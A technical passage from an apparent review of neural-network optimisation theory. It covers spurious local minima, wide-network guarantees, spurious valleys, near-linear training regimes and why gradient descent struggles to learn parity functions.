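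The counts from Huang and colleagues show which families disappear. With 17 teacher units, the runs ended as follows:

| Anti-aligned units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0 |

Adding one unit eliminates the minima with a single anti-aligned unit, and the equations also have no stable solution of that kind. Minima with two or more anti-aligned units remain, and slightly more runs end with four than before. Huang and colleagues found that these remaining minima are not the old ones with an idle unit added. Old minima extended that way were unstable, and descent moved away from them after a small random push.

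The figures for the wider students need some caution. In a second table, which compares training methods, plain gradient descent succeeds in 13.25% of runs with 17 student units and 64.18% with 18, but only 77.50% with 19, far below the 99.63% above. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. When they trained the outgoing weights as well, 99.48% of runs with 19 units succeeded. Safran and Shamir's results also fit the higher figure better, at least as a measure of how many runs avoid false minima. They found no false minima in 1,000 runs with 17 teacher and 19 student units, but should have found over 200 if more than a fifth of runs got trapped. The lower figure may come from counting slow runs as failures.

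The estimates for one extra unit differ less, but still noticeably. In a third table from Huang and colleagues, 57.5% of runs reach the global minimum, 36.9% end at false minima and the rest reach neither, while Safran and Shamir found false minima in 20.9% of runs. In all the counts, one extra unit helps substantially but leaves many runs stuck, which contradicts a remark by Huang and colleagues that nearly all runs then reach zero error.

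Training the outgoing weights made no difference at equal width, where 13.24% of runs succeeded. Fixing the length of every student vector made results worse for wide students, because spare units could no longer shrink to zero and kept adding to the output.

### Traps that survive any number of units

Adding more units does not always remove the remaining traps. The linear-fit trap exists at every width, and another trap persists at every width even with Gaussian inputs and no biases. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. Every student with three or more units has a false minimum on this problem. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof of this result.

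They first proved, much as Safran and Shamir had, that a three-unit student has a false minimum. One of its units can be split into any number of copies that share its direction, and the result is still a local minimum. The earlier splitting theorem does not apply here because it requires the teacher's vectors to be perpendicular to each other, which is impossible for three vectors in a plane.

Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that, at any critical point of such problems with two inputs and positive outgoing weights, the student's units point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has units. For the three-unit teacher, a student with a thousand units would have at most six distinct directions, and its other units would repeat them.

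Adding a linear skip connection, a trainable term $b\cdot x$ in the output, can remove false minima where adding width does not. The identity for ReLU suggests that this helps because a reversed unit differs from a correct one only by a linear term, which the skip connection can supply, so the other units no longer have to compensate. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that a network with a skip connection has no false minimum with non-negative outgoing weights if the student has at least as many units as the teacher, the teacher's outgoing weights are positive, and the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane. They conjecture that the last condition is unnecessary. The theorem describes the loss surface and does not guarantee that gradient descent converges.

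It also does not cover the trap on XOR. If a network with biases has all its units on for every point in a finite data set, it is linear on those points, and adding a linear term keeps it linear. The best linear fit therefore remains a local minimum. Christof and Kowalczyk note that their results extend to networks with skip connections for this reason.

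## Wide networks: what extra units guarantee and what training runs show

Adding one or two extra units sharply reduced the number of trapped runs in the ReLU simulations by Huang and colleagues, but some traps remained. Much wider networks are easier to analyse. If a hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, then for almost any hidden weights, the output weights alone can fit any targets. Such networks can still have bad local minima, even with ordinary sigmoid units, although several researchers concluded otherwise in the early 1990s. A weaker guarantee does hold.

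### As many hidden units as examples

Suppose a network has $m$ hidden units and one linear output, and let $H_{ij}$ be the output of hidden unit $j$ on example $i$. With outgoing weights $v$ and targets $y$, the squared error is $\|Hv-y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to $v$ is $2H^\top(Hv-y)$. If the $N$ rows of $H$ are linearly independent, this gradient is zero only when $Hv=y$, so every critical point with independent rows fits the data exactly. From any other point with independent rows, moving $v$ in a straight line to an exact solution steadily lowers the error to zero.

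Independent rows require at least $N$ hidden units, or $N-1$ if the output has a bias, since the bias acts like a unit that is always on. With that many units, almost all hidden weights give independent rows if the inputs are distinct and the output function is suitable. The proof uses the fact that an analytic function, meaning one that equals its own power series near every point, is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For smooth units like sigmoids, the determinant of $H$ is an analytic function of the hidden weights, so if one setting of the weights gives a nonzero determinant, almost all settings do.

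Nguyen and Hein find such a setting with steep sigmoids. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, three units could switch on at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Together with the constant for the bias, their outputs are approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant 1.

Not every nonlinear activation function works. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* gives the example of units that compute $z^p$ with one input and no bias. Doubling the input multiplies every unit's output by $2^p$, so the rows of unit outputs for inputs 1 and 2 are always proportional, however many units there are.

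### The gap in the proof

Poston and colleagues applied this kind of argument to local minima in 1991. Yu (1992), in *Can backpropagation error surface not have local minima*, went further and claimed that a network able to fit any targets on $t$ distinct inputs, such as one with a single hidden layer of $t-1$ units, has no suboptimal local minima. Hamey (1994), in *Comments on "Can backpropagation error surface not have local minima?"*, pointed out that the proof was flawed, which left the claims unproved. Yu replied that the problem could be avoided, and in 1995 Yu and Chen published a theorem of the same kind. The XOR network with three hidden units later provided a counterexample.

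As in that network, the proof fails for hidden weights that make the rows of $H$ linearly dependent. These weights form a set of zero volume, but a local minimum can still occur there.

One unit and one example are enough to show this. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, mention a unit that squares its input. With input 1 and target 1, the error is

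$$E(v,w)=(1-vw^2)^2 .$$

The unit fits the example whenever $w\ne0$ and $v=1/w^2$. At $w=0$ and $v=-1$, the error is 1. At nearby points, $v$ is still negative, so the output $vw^2$ is zero or negative and the error is at least 1, which makes the point a spurious local minimum. Changing $w$ to 0.1 raises the error to 1.02, and an exact fit then requires raising $v$ from $-1$ to 100.

Gradient flow reaches these minima from many starting points. It keeps $w^2-2v^2$ constant, so a run that starts with $v<0$ and $|w|<\sqrt2\,|v|$ ends at $w=0$ with error 1. For example, a run from $(v,w)=(-1,1)$ ends at $(-0.71,0)$. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with the same variance, about 30% of runs fail, whatever the variance.

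Adding units does not remove these minima, but it can make failure rare. With $m$ squaring units, any point where every $w_j$ is zero and every $v_j$ is negative is a bad local minimum, by the same argument. But gradient flow fails only if every unit starts in the unfavourable region, which happens in about seven runs in a million with ten units.

### What survives in deep networks

Nguyen and Hein extended the argument to networks of any depth, under conditions that exclude the exceptional weights. They assume distinct inputs, a smooth and strictly increasing output function such as a sigmoid or softplus, and a loss whose derivative vanishes only at its minimum. One hidden layer must have at least $N-1$ units. A critical point is then a global minimum if

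- the outputs of the wide layer, together with the constant for the bias, have rank $N$, and
- every weight matrix beyond the one directly above the wide layer has full column rank.

The first condition ensures that the error signals just above the wide layer are zero. The second ensures that the error signals at the output are then zero too. As in Gori and Tesi's theorem, the layers above the wide layer cannot get wider towards the output.

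Their main theorem replaces the condition on the wide layer's outputs with a requirement that the Hessian with respect to the weights directly above that layer, possibly together with other weights above them, be nonsingular. But a layer of $N$ or more units, plus the constant, gives more than $N$ columns of $N$ numbers, which are always linearly dependent. Some change to the weights above the layer then leaves every output unchanged, so the Hessian is singular everywhere. The theorem therefore applies only when the layer has exactly $N-1$ units, a limitation that the two conditions above do not have.

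Nguyen and Hein argued that singular critical points should be rare, because adding almost any linear term to a smooth function removes them. But a wide network's spare weights create flat directions everywhere, so its loss is not a typical smooth function in this respect. They also conjectured that low-rank weight matrices cannot produce bad minima, because nearby full-rank matrices let the network express more. Such reasoning is unsafe because, as with the squaring unit, nearby weights may fit the example only with a much larger outgoing weight.

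*Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (2017) extends this approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. The width requirement is realistic for some of these networks. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* notes that the ImageNet competition had about 1.2 million training images, while the widest layers of two well-known networks, VGG and Inception, have 3 million and 1.3 million units. Language models, by contrast, train on trillions of words or word fragments, far more than the number of units in any layer.

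### Bad minima at every width

Ding and colleagues showed that sigmoid units behave no better than squaring units, which are less common. The simplest version of their construction has inputs $-1$, 0 and 1 with targets 0, 3 and 0, and any number of logistic hidden units. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight of zero, a bias of $-1$ and a positive outgoing weight, and the outgoing weights add up to 3.72. The network then outputs 1 for every input, so the squared error is $1+4+1=6$.

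The targets form a hump, but small changes to these weights can only bend the output the other way. The output errors are $(1,-2,1)$. If the weights change slightly, to biases $b_j$, incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weights $v_j$, the error changes by

$$2\sum_j v_j\big[\sigma(b_j-w_j)+\sigma(b_j+w_j)-2\sigma(b_j)\big]+\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ is the change in the three outputs. The logistic function curves upwards at negative values, so each square bracket is positive or zero while $b_j\pm w_j$ stays negative. The error therefore cannot fall below 6, even with a thousand units. Three units can fit the data exactly, so this is a spurious local minimum. It directly contradicts the theorem of Yu and Chen.

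This example depends on the targets having exactly zero correlation with the inputs, which makes the best linear fit a constant. If the third target were 0.1 instead of 0, the constant output would no longer be a critical point. The main theorem of Ding and colleagues also relies on targets chosen to suit the inputs. It covers networks of any depth and width whose last hidden layer has at least two units. For almost any set of at least three inputs, it shows that some targets produce a bad minimum, provided there are more than $d^2/2+3d/2$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension.

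They removed the restriction for some networks. A network with logistic units, one input and one hidden layer has bad minima for a set of targets with positive volume when there are more than five examples, even if it has at least as many units as examples, so small changes to the targets do not always remove the minimum. They also proved that almost all targets produce bad minima in sufficiently wide networks of ReLU or other partly linear units when there are more than $d+1$ examples, which is consistent with the linear-fit trap. For deeper networks of sigmoid units, they leave open whether typical targets ever produce bad minima.

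Wide networks of logistic units have no bad local minima when there are only one or two training examples. Ding and colleagues began by proving these two cases and conjectured that the result held in general. Their proof did not extend to three examples, which led them to a counterexample to the conjecture.

### No bad valleys

Wide networks can have bad local minima, but they have no spurious valleys. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines these using the set of all weights whose loss is at most some level $c$. This set may fall into separate connected pieces, and a spurious valley is a piece that contains no global minimum. If there are none, every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

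Venturi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of at least $N$ units has no spurious valleys, for any continuous output function and convex loss. For sigmoid units, one can build the path in steps:

1. If the rows of $H$ are dependent, some hidden unit's outputs are a combination of the other units' outputs. Shift its outgoing weight to the others, keeping the network's output constant, until its outgoing weight is zero.
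2. Change that unit's incoming weights, which now have no effect on the output, until its outputs are independent of the others.
3. Repeat until the rows of $H$ are independent, then move the output weights straight to an exact solution.

Bad local minima still exist because the loss stays constant during the first two steps. In the example with three inputs, the local minimum lies in a flat region, where lowering one unit's outgoing weight and raising another's leaves the error at 6. Once the first weight is slightly negative, giving that unit a small incoming weight produces a hump in the network's output and lowers the error. Whether a point is a local minimum depends only on nearby points, while whether it lies in a valley also depends on long paths to the edge of the flat region.

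*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* describes bad local minima in sigmoid networks as connected sets that can be left along a path on which the loss never increases. It proves that every suboptimal local minimum belongs to such a set in extremely wide networks whose later layers narrow towards the output.

*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* proves that a deep network's loss surface has no bad basins if the last hidden layer has at least $N$ units, where $N$ is the number of training examples. A bad basin is a bounded set of suboptimal local minima surrounded by higher error. The paper also shows that no smaller width guarantees this. For any $N$ distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are targets for which a network with $N-1$ hidden units and no output bias has a suboptimal local minimum where every small parameter change raises the error.

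Gradient descent does not follow the paths in these proofs. In a flat region the gradient is zero, so descent stops instead of moving to the edge. The loss for the squaring unit has no spurious valley, but 30% of training runs still get stuck. Venturi and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of valleys is "not sufficient to guarantee convergence of local descent algorithms".

The guarantee also depends on the number of examples. Venturi and colleagues prove that, for any width, some data distribution creates arbitrarily bad valleys for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU, softplus or logistic units, provided the network has at least two inputs. These valleys have positive volume, so some random starts land in them. The distribution must depend on the width, since a network with $N$ or more units has no bad valleys on $N$ examples.

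Venturi and colleagues' results are more encouraging for a fixed data distribution. If the units are ReLUs with random incoming weights, changing only the output weights can bring the error close to the lowest that any function could achieve. For sufficiently regular targets, the gap is roughly proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of units. Valleys can still exist, but random starts can avoid all of them down to this level of error. Since the squared error is convex in the output weights, gradient descent on those weights alone would find the best values. The researchers add that training all the weights usually works better and may need fewer units.

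### Proofs about descent: the near-linear regime

Other work proves that gradient descent reaches zero training error in very wide networks by showing that it finds an exact solution close to its starting point. These proofs hold even if the surface has bad minima.

Let $r$ be the vector of output errors on the training examples, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights $\theta$. Under gradient flow on $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$,

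$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-J^\top r,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-JJ^\top r .$$

Jacot and colleagues introduced the matrix $JJ^\top$ in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue stays at or above some $\lambda>0$, the errors shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the weights move a total distance of at most $\|r(0)\|/\sqrt\lambda$.

Width keeps the eigenvalue from falling. Suppose the network divides the sum of its hidden units' contributions by $\sqrt m$. The kernel is then an average over the units, and it converges as $m$ grows. The limit on the total distance the weights move does not grow with $m$, so a typical unit's weights move only about $1/\sqrt m$ of that distance. In a wide network the units therefore barely change, so $J$ stays nearly constant and the network behaves almost like a linear model. Simon Du and co-authors used this approach to prove that gradient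 descent reaches a global minimum, and others extended it to deep networks.

These proofs require enormous widths. According to Ding and colleagues, the early proofs needed at least on the order of $N^6$ units for $N$ training examples, which is about $10^{18}$ units for 1,000 examples. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* cites another proof that needed $N^{10}$. The proofs show only that these widths are sufficient, so narrower networks may succeed too.

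A more serious limitation is that the hidden units hardly learn anything, because their features stay close to their random starting values. Networks in practice change their features substantially. Ding and colleagues cite numerical evidence that practical training differs from this "lazy" regime, and in 2020 Goldblum and colleagues found that ResNets, deep networks with skip connections, did not conform to the theory. The near-linear proofs therefore fully answer the question for an extreme case, but they do not explain most successful training.

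### A convergence theorem for general architectures

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) drops the requirement that the weights stay near their starting point. Its theorem covers many architectures built from smooth components, including transformers, the networks behind current language models. Only one layer needs to be wide. In a transformer, the last feedforward block is wide enough if it has more than $Nd$ hidden units, where $d$ is the output dimension. The inputs must come from a continuous distribution, which excludes exact coincidences.

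From almost every starting point, gradient descent then reaches a region where the gradient is small, as long as the learning rate is below a limit set by the local smoothness of the loss. The theorem excludes finitely many learning rates and allows a tiny adjustment to the scale of the layers. Under common initialisations, the learning-rate limit depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, and does not shrink just because a layer is wide.

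Proving that the gradient becomes small is a modest result. If every step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared gradient, the gradient cannot stay large forever, because the loss cannot fall below zero. But the theorem establishes a suitable step size for complicated networks without assuming that the curvature is bounded everywhere. It also gives a bound on the loss that shrinks at each step by a factor depending on the smallest eigenvalue of $JJ^\top$, which Wang proves is positive throughout training.

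A positive eigenvalue at every step does not ensure that the loss reaches zero, because the eigenvalues may shrink too quickly. For example, if each step $s=1,2,3,\dots$ multiplied the bound by $1-1/(s+1)^2$, the bound would keep falling but never drop below half its starting value.

Wang also proves that all critical points outside an exceptional set of zero volume are global minima. As with the output layer, this is because $J^\top r=0$ implies $r=0$ when $JJ^\top$ is invertible. Wang states that this does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum, since descent may approach a bad critical point in the exceptional set from outside. The failed runs of the squaring unit converge to such a point, $w=0$, without reaching it in finite time.

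### Measurements on trained networks

The theorems don't establish how often gradient descent gets stuck, so researchers have examined the loss surfaces of networks they trained. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final weights. For networks that trained successfully, the loss usually fell smoothly along this line, without large rises.

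Such a profile cannot show that the endpoint is a global minimum. On the one-weight curve $3w^4-4w^3-12w^2+32$, the error falls steadily from 29.7 at $w=-0.5$ to 27 at $w=-1$, which is a bad minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues also acknowledged a selection effect, as Nguyen and Hein note. The good performance of the networks people use may be connected to how easy they are to train, since architectures that get stuck are less likely to become standard.

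In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues searched for critical points on the error surfaces of small networks and measured the share of directions in which the surface curves downwards at each point. This share tended to be larger at critical points with higher error. The result suggested that high-error critical points are mostly saddles, and that saddles rather than bad minima slow down training.

A rough probability argument supports this view, but it assumes that the curvatures in different directions are independent, which they are not in a real network. If each of 100 independent directions were equally likely to curve up or down, fewer than one critical point in $10^{30}$ would curve upwards in all of them. In a real network, a single cause can remove all the descending directions at once, as when every hidden unit curves the wrong way in the three-input example. Many saddles therefore do not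 rule out bad minima, and descent is more likely to end in a minimum than at a saddle.

In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation by relating the loss of a ReLU network to a spin glass, a physics model of many randomly interacting magnets. Local minima in this model have errors close to the global optimum, and *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* adds that the number of bad minima decreases quickly with distance from that optimum. The comparison assumes that different paths through the network make independent random contributions. But in a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the 7.84 million paths to each output carry only 784 different input values. Their contributions are therefore far from independent, so the model is weak evidence about real networks.

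In image classifiers, other researchers found curved, low-loss paths between the solutions from separate training runs, although the straight line between two solutions may cross a barrier of higher loss. Ding and colleagues point out that this is evidence against bad basins but does not rule out flat bad minima. The paths also start and end at good solutions, so they provide little evidence about regions where a run might fail.

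Goldblum and colleagues proved that suboptimal local minima are widespread in neural networks, then used the theory to choose starting weights from which training ended in poor minima. Their experiments show that bad minima also occur outside tiny networks and specially chosen data. Because they chose starting weights that would make training fail, the experiments do not measure how often ordinary training fails. Together with the success of standard initialisation, the results suggest that large networks have bad minima but that training from ordinary starting weights mostly avoids them.

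### What a low training loss can prove

If a run's training loss is close to the lowest value the loss could possibly take, it is also close to the global minimum. For example, squared error cannot be negative, so a run with a total error of 0.001 is within 0.001 of the global minimum, whatever the rest of the loss surface looks like. One such run does not show that runs from other starting points would succeed, or that the surface has no bad minima.

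The loss also limits the number of classification mistakes. With two classes and a cut-off of ½, each misclassified example adds at least $\ln2\approx0.69$ to the total cross-entropy. An average loss of 0.01 over a million examples therefore allows at most about 14,400 mistakes. Those mistakes could include every example of a rare class.

A low training loss is weak evidence that the network has learned a useful rule, because a layer with as many units as examples can fit random targets as exactly as meaningful ones. Venturi and colleagues criticize their own finite-data theorem on related grounds, since its proof does not account for the structure that matters for performance on new examples.

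A loss that levels off well above zero is much harder to interpret. Language models usually have too few weights to memorise all their training text, so their lowest attainable loss is above zero, and nobody knows its exact value. A run that levels off might be near that value, on a plateau or at a bad minimum. If another run of the same network reaches a lower loss on the same data, the first run was not at a global minimum. Even if several runs reach the same loss, they may all be at equally bad minima, as many were in the ReLU simulations.

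Gradient descent may also take too long to reach a low loss, even on a surface without bad valleys. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, note that neural networks can represent some functions that gradient descent cannot learn in a practical number of steps. An explanation of successful training must therefore depend on some property of the functions that people train networks to learn, because an explanation that applied equally to every function would wrongly predict success on these too.

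## Parity: failure to learn without bad local minima

Parity is the standard example of a function that a network can represent but gradient descent cannot learn in a practical number of steps. The parity of a subset $S$ of $d$ bits is 1 if an odd number of the bits in $S$ are 1, and 0 otherwise. XOR is the parity of two bits. The network is trained on random inputs with their correct outputs, but is not given $S$.

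A small ReLU network can compute any parity because the answer depends only on $k$, the number of ones in $S$. For three bits,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(k)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-2)$$

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for $k=0,1,2,3$, and each further bit needs one more unit. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a version for outputs of $\pm1$ that has $|S|+1$ units and weights of moderate size.

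Finding $S$ is easy too. Let $v_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the $v_i$ modulo 2. If the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have outputs 1, 1 and 0, the first and third equations give $v_3=1$, the second then gives $v_2=0$, and the first gives $v_1=1$. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine $S$ more than 99.9% of the time, and Gaussian elimination finds it almost instantly.

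Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units on randomly chosen parities, using the hinge loss. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew. At around 30 bits, accuracy was still at chance after a reasonable training time, even though the networks had 300 hidden units and 45 are enough to represent the function.

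A wide enough network can fit any finite training set, but it may still fail to predict parity on inputs outside that set. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, trained networks with 3 to 80 hidden units on 15 of the 16 cases of four-bit parity. Even in runs that fitted all 15 cases, the average error on the missing case was worse than chance. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so the four cases most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. The theorems about parity therefore mostly concern the loss averaged over all possible inputs, which memorising a small sample barely improves.

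### Why the gradient carries almost no information

The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated. If bits and outputs are coded as $\pm1$, the parity of $S$ is the product of the bits in $S$. Multiplying the parities of two different subsets gives the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of them. The result is $+1$ for half of all inputs and $-1$ for the other half, so its average is zero.

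Now take a network with output $N(x)$, a target $h(x)$ and squared error. The slope with respect to a weight $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(N-h)^2\big]=\mathbb E\Big[N\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial\theta}\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[h\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every target. The second is the correlation between the target and the function $g=\partial N/\partial\theta$. Because the $2^d$ parities are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with $g$ add up to $\mathbb E[g^2]$, so the average square is only $\mathbb E[g^2]/2^d$.

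Summing this over all the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved. At any fixed weights, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G^2$ bounds the mean squared length of the vector of derivatives $\partial N/\partial\theta$. For 30 bits, the choice of target typically changes the gradient by at most about $0.00003\,G$. The first step of descent is therefore almost the same for nearly every parity, and so is each later step, unless the number of steps is exponential in $d$. The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not avoid the problem.

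Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that for moderate $d$ the difference is far below machine precision. But single-precision rounding would hide a difference of this relative size only at about 48 bits or more, so sampling noise better explains the failure at 30 bits. A batch of $b$ examples estimates the gradient with an error of about $G/\sqrt b$, so the target's effect would stand out in a single step only with about a billion examples, roughly the number of possible 30-bit inputs.

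### Statistical queries and precision

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, had already proved a general theorem of this kind. In his model, the learner can query only the average of some function of the input and output, not individual examples, and receives an answer correct to within a tolerance $\tau$. Each component of the gradient is such an average. He proved that no such learner can learn an unknown parity with a number of queries and a precision $1/\tau$ that both grow only polynomially with $d$.

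The reason is that, by the same sum of squares, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can shift a given average by more than $\tau$. The same answer is valid for all the other parities, so a query may rule out no more than $1/\tau^2$ candidates. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is at most a million of about $10^{30}$ candidates per query, so finding the right one can take about $10^{24}$ queries.

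*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem* points out that the theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computational complexity. The theorem doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, because elimination uses individual examples exactly. That also makes elimination fragile, since a wrong label produces a wrong equation. The same paper reports that nobody knew an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels.

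Gradient descent is limited in the same way only if its gradients are imprecise enough. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, studied stochastic gradient descent with each gradient component clipped to between $-1$ and 1 and rounded to a multiple of $\rho$. With batches much larger than $\log(d)/\rho^2$, it can learn no more than statistical queries can. With batches smaller than $1/(8\rho)$, it can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination, given a suitable network and starting weights. For $\rho=0.001$, these thresholds are a million times $\log(d)$ examples and 125 examples.

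Batch size matters because each example contributes only $1/b$ of the average gradient, and rounding that is too coarse can erase that contribution. Gradient descent on a full training set of $m$ examples can likewise imitate any learner that uses those examples if $\rho<1/(8m)$.

The networks in these proofs are designed to run a program, so they give no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with a little noise cannot learn random parities in polynomial time. It also reports an experiment in which a ReLU network with three hidden layers failed to learn parity from random starting weights.

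### One fixed parity

Kearns's theorem shows that every statistical-query learner fails on some parity, but no single parity is hard for all of them. For any given parity, such as the parity of all $d$ bits, a program that always outputs it "learns" it immediately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to the random choice of $S$. They note that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, can solve the full parity.

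Shoshani and Shamir object that standard methods also fail on the full parity in practice. They proved that training fails for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units that start from Gaussian weights and are trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. Their loss is $-\mathbb E[N(x)\,h(x)]$, which is 0 when all the weights are zero and $-1$ when the network computes the parity exactly. With high probability, the loss stays within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero unless the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large in $|S|$.

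The gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether the unit is on. For a unit with random Gaussian weights and no bias, the average squared correlation is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. Some weights do give a strong signal. For example, if all the incoming weights are equal, the correlation with the full parity of 31 bits is about 0.07 in absolute value, thousands of times larger than the typical correlation with a randomly chosen parity. But gradient descent from random Gaussian weights is little more than a random walk, which is very unlikely to find such weights.

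*Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) also finds that, for parities of all or nearly all the bits, success depends on how the weights are initialised.

Shoshani and Shamir's theorem supports the general explanation but does not directly cover the failures at 30 bits, because its constants are large. With starting weights and noise of standard deviation 1, a network just wide enough to represent the full parity, and a million training steps, the theorem applies only above roughly 2,200 bits. It also relies on an unusual loss, although a similar result holds for a single ReLU unit trained on squared error.

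### A surface without bad minima

None of these arguments involves local minima. Furman and colleagues therefore chose a model that can represent parities but has a loss surface simple enough to analyse, the tree tensor network. Tree tensor networks generalise deep linear networks by replacing the chain of matrices with a tree. Each node combines the vectors from the nodes below it using a function that is linear in each vector separately. The simplest such function is the product $xy$.

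We can code the bit 0 as the vector $(1,0)$ and 1 as $(0,1)$. An XOR node then has $2\times2\times2$ weights, each equal to 1 if its third index is the XOR of the first two and 0 otherwise. A balanced tree of $n-1$ such nodes computes the parity of $n$ bits, and other choices of weights give the parities of smaller subsets. Kearns's theorem therefore applies to tree tensor networks, as it does to ReLU networks.

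Furman and colleagues assume squared error averaged over all inputs and a target that the network can represent exactly. They prove that a local minimum is then global if its weights have minimum norm, meaning that no weights with a smaller sum of squares compute the same function. Gradient flow that starts from minimum-norm weights keeps them at minimum norm. If the weights do not have minimum norm, some path still leads to lower error without the error ever rising, but false minima, which are local but not global, can exist. In one example, the squared weights at a false minimum sum to 14, while other weights whose squares sum to 8 compute the same function.

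The proof shows how a point can fail to be a local minimum and still be very hard to leave. At a suboptimal critical point with minimum norm, some connections between nodes are partly idle, meaning that they could carry more dimensions than they use. Take a connected group of $N$ nodes joined by such connections. Sending a new signal along the idle dimensions has no effect if even one node in the group stays unchanged, because that node ignores the signal. If all $N$ nodes change together by an amount proportional to $t$, the output changes in proportion to $t^N$, and the loss changes by

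$$-a\,t^N+b\,t^{2N},\qquad a,b>0 .$$

This is negative for small $t$, so the point is not a local minimum. But with ten nodes and $t=0.1$, $t^N$ is only one ten-billionth.

The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem on minimum-norm minima and a second theorem, that every suboptimal critical point has idle connections of this kind. AI models wrote the Lean proofs, and the researchers checked that the formal statements matched their own. The formalisation exposed a gap in the original argument for the case where the target is zero everywhere, and the researchers fixed it. They did not formalise the result about paths.

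### The parity saddle

For the full parity, with $n$ a power of two, one critical point has every weight equal to ½. The network then gives the answers 0 and 1 the same score for every input. Furman and colleagues prove that within a small distance $r$ of this point, the loss can fall by at most

$$C\,r^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$. They call this a saddle of order at least $n/2$. The bound arises because the output stays uncorrelated with the parity until the root and all $n/2$ of the nodes that read the input have changed. They conjecture that the true order is $n-2$, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits. In linear networks, saddles become flatter as layers are added. Here the flatness grows with the number of bits, and a tree for 32 bits has only five layers.

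To see how slow the escape can be, suppose the loss along the escape path falls as $s^k$ at distance $s$ from the saddle. Gradient flow then follows $ds/dt=k\,s^{k-1}$, and for $k>2$ the time to get from a small distance $s_0$ to distance 1 is about

$$\frac{1}{k(k-2)\,s_0^{\,k-2}} .$$

With 32 bits, $k$ is at least 17. At $k=17$, escaping from a distance of 0.1 takes about 4 trillion units of time, compared with about one unit for a strict saddle with $k=2$. Gradient descent faces no barrier here, but it would take too long to escape in any practical run.

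The flatness is another way in which the gradient lacks information about the parity. Close to the saddle, the part of the gradient that depends on the parity is at most proportional to $r^{n/2}$.

This analysis does not prove that the saddle makes parity hard for tree tensor networks. Kearns's theorem concerns an unknown parity, while the saddle belongs to one fixed parity, and Furman and colleagues do not prove that typical runs pass near it. No barrier surrounds the saddle, so noise might also carry the weights away from it. Furman and colleagues offer degenerate saddles as a possible explanation, and they note that the theory of noisy escape has yet to be extended to such saddles.

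Unlike tree tensor networks, ordinary networks can have bad minima when learning parity. The best linear fit to a parity of two or more bits is a constant, so a ReLU network with biases can get stuck in the linear-fit trap, where it does no better than guessing. Tree tensor networks also differ from ordinary networks in that they read each input only once and cannot use an intermediate result in several places. Even tensor networks can have bad minima if their connections form a ring, they cannot represent the target exactly, or the loss is not squared error.

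The bound on gradient information holds for any architecture, so removing every bad minimum from an ordinary network would not be enough for gradient descent to learn a random parity of many bits.

### Training that is hard for every algorithm

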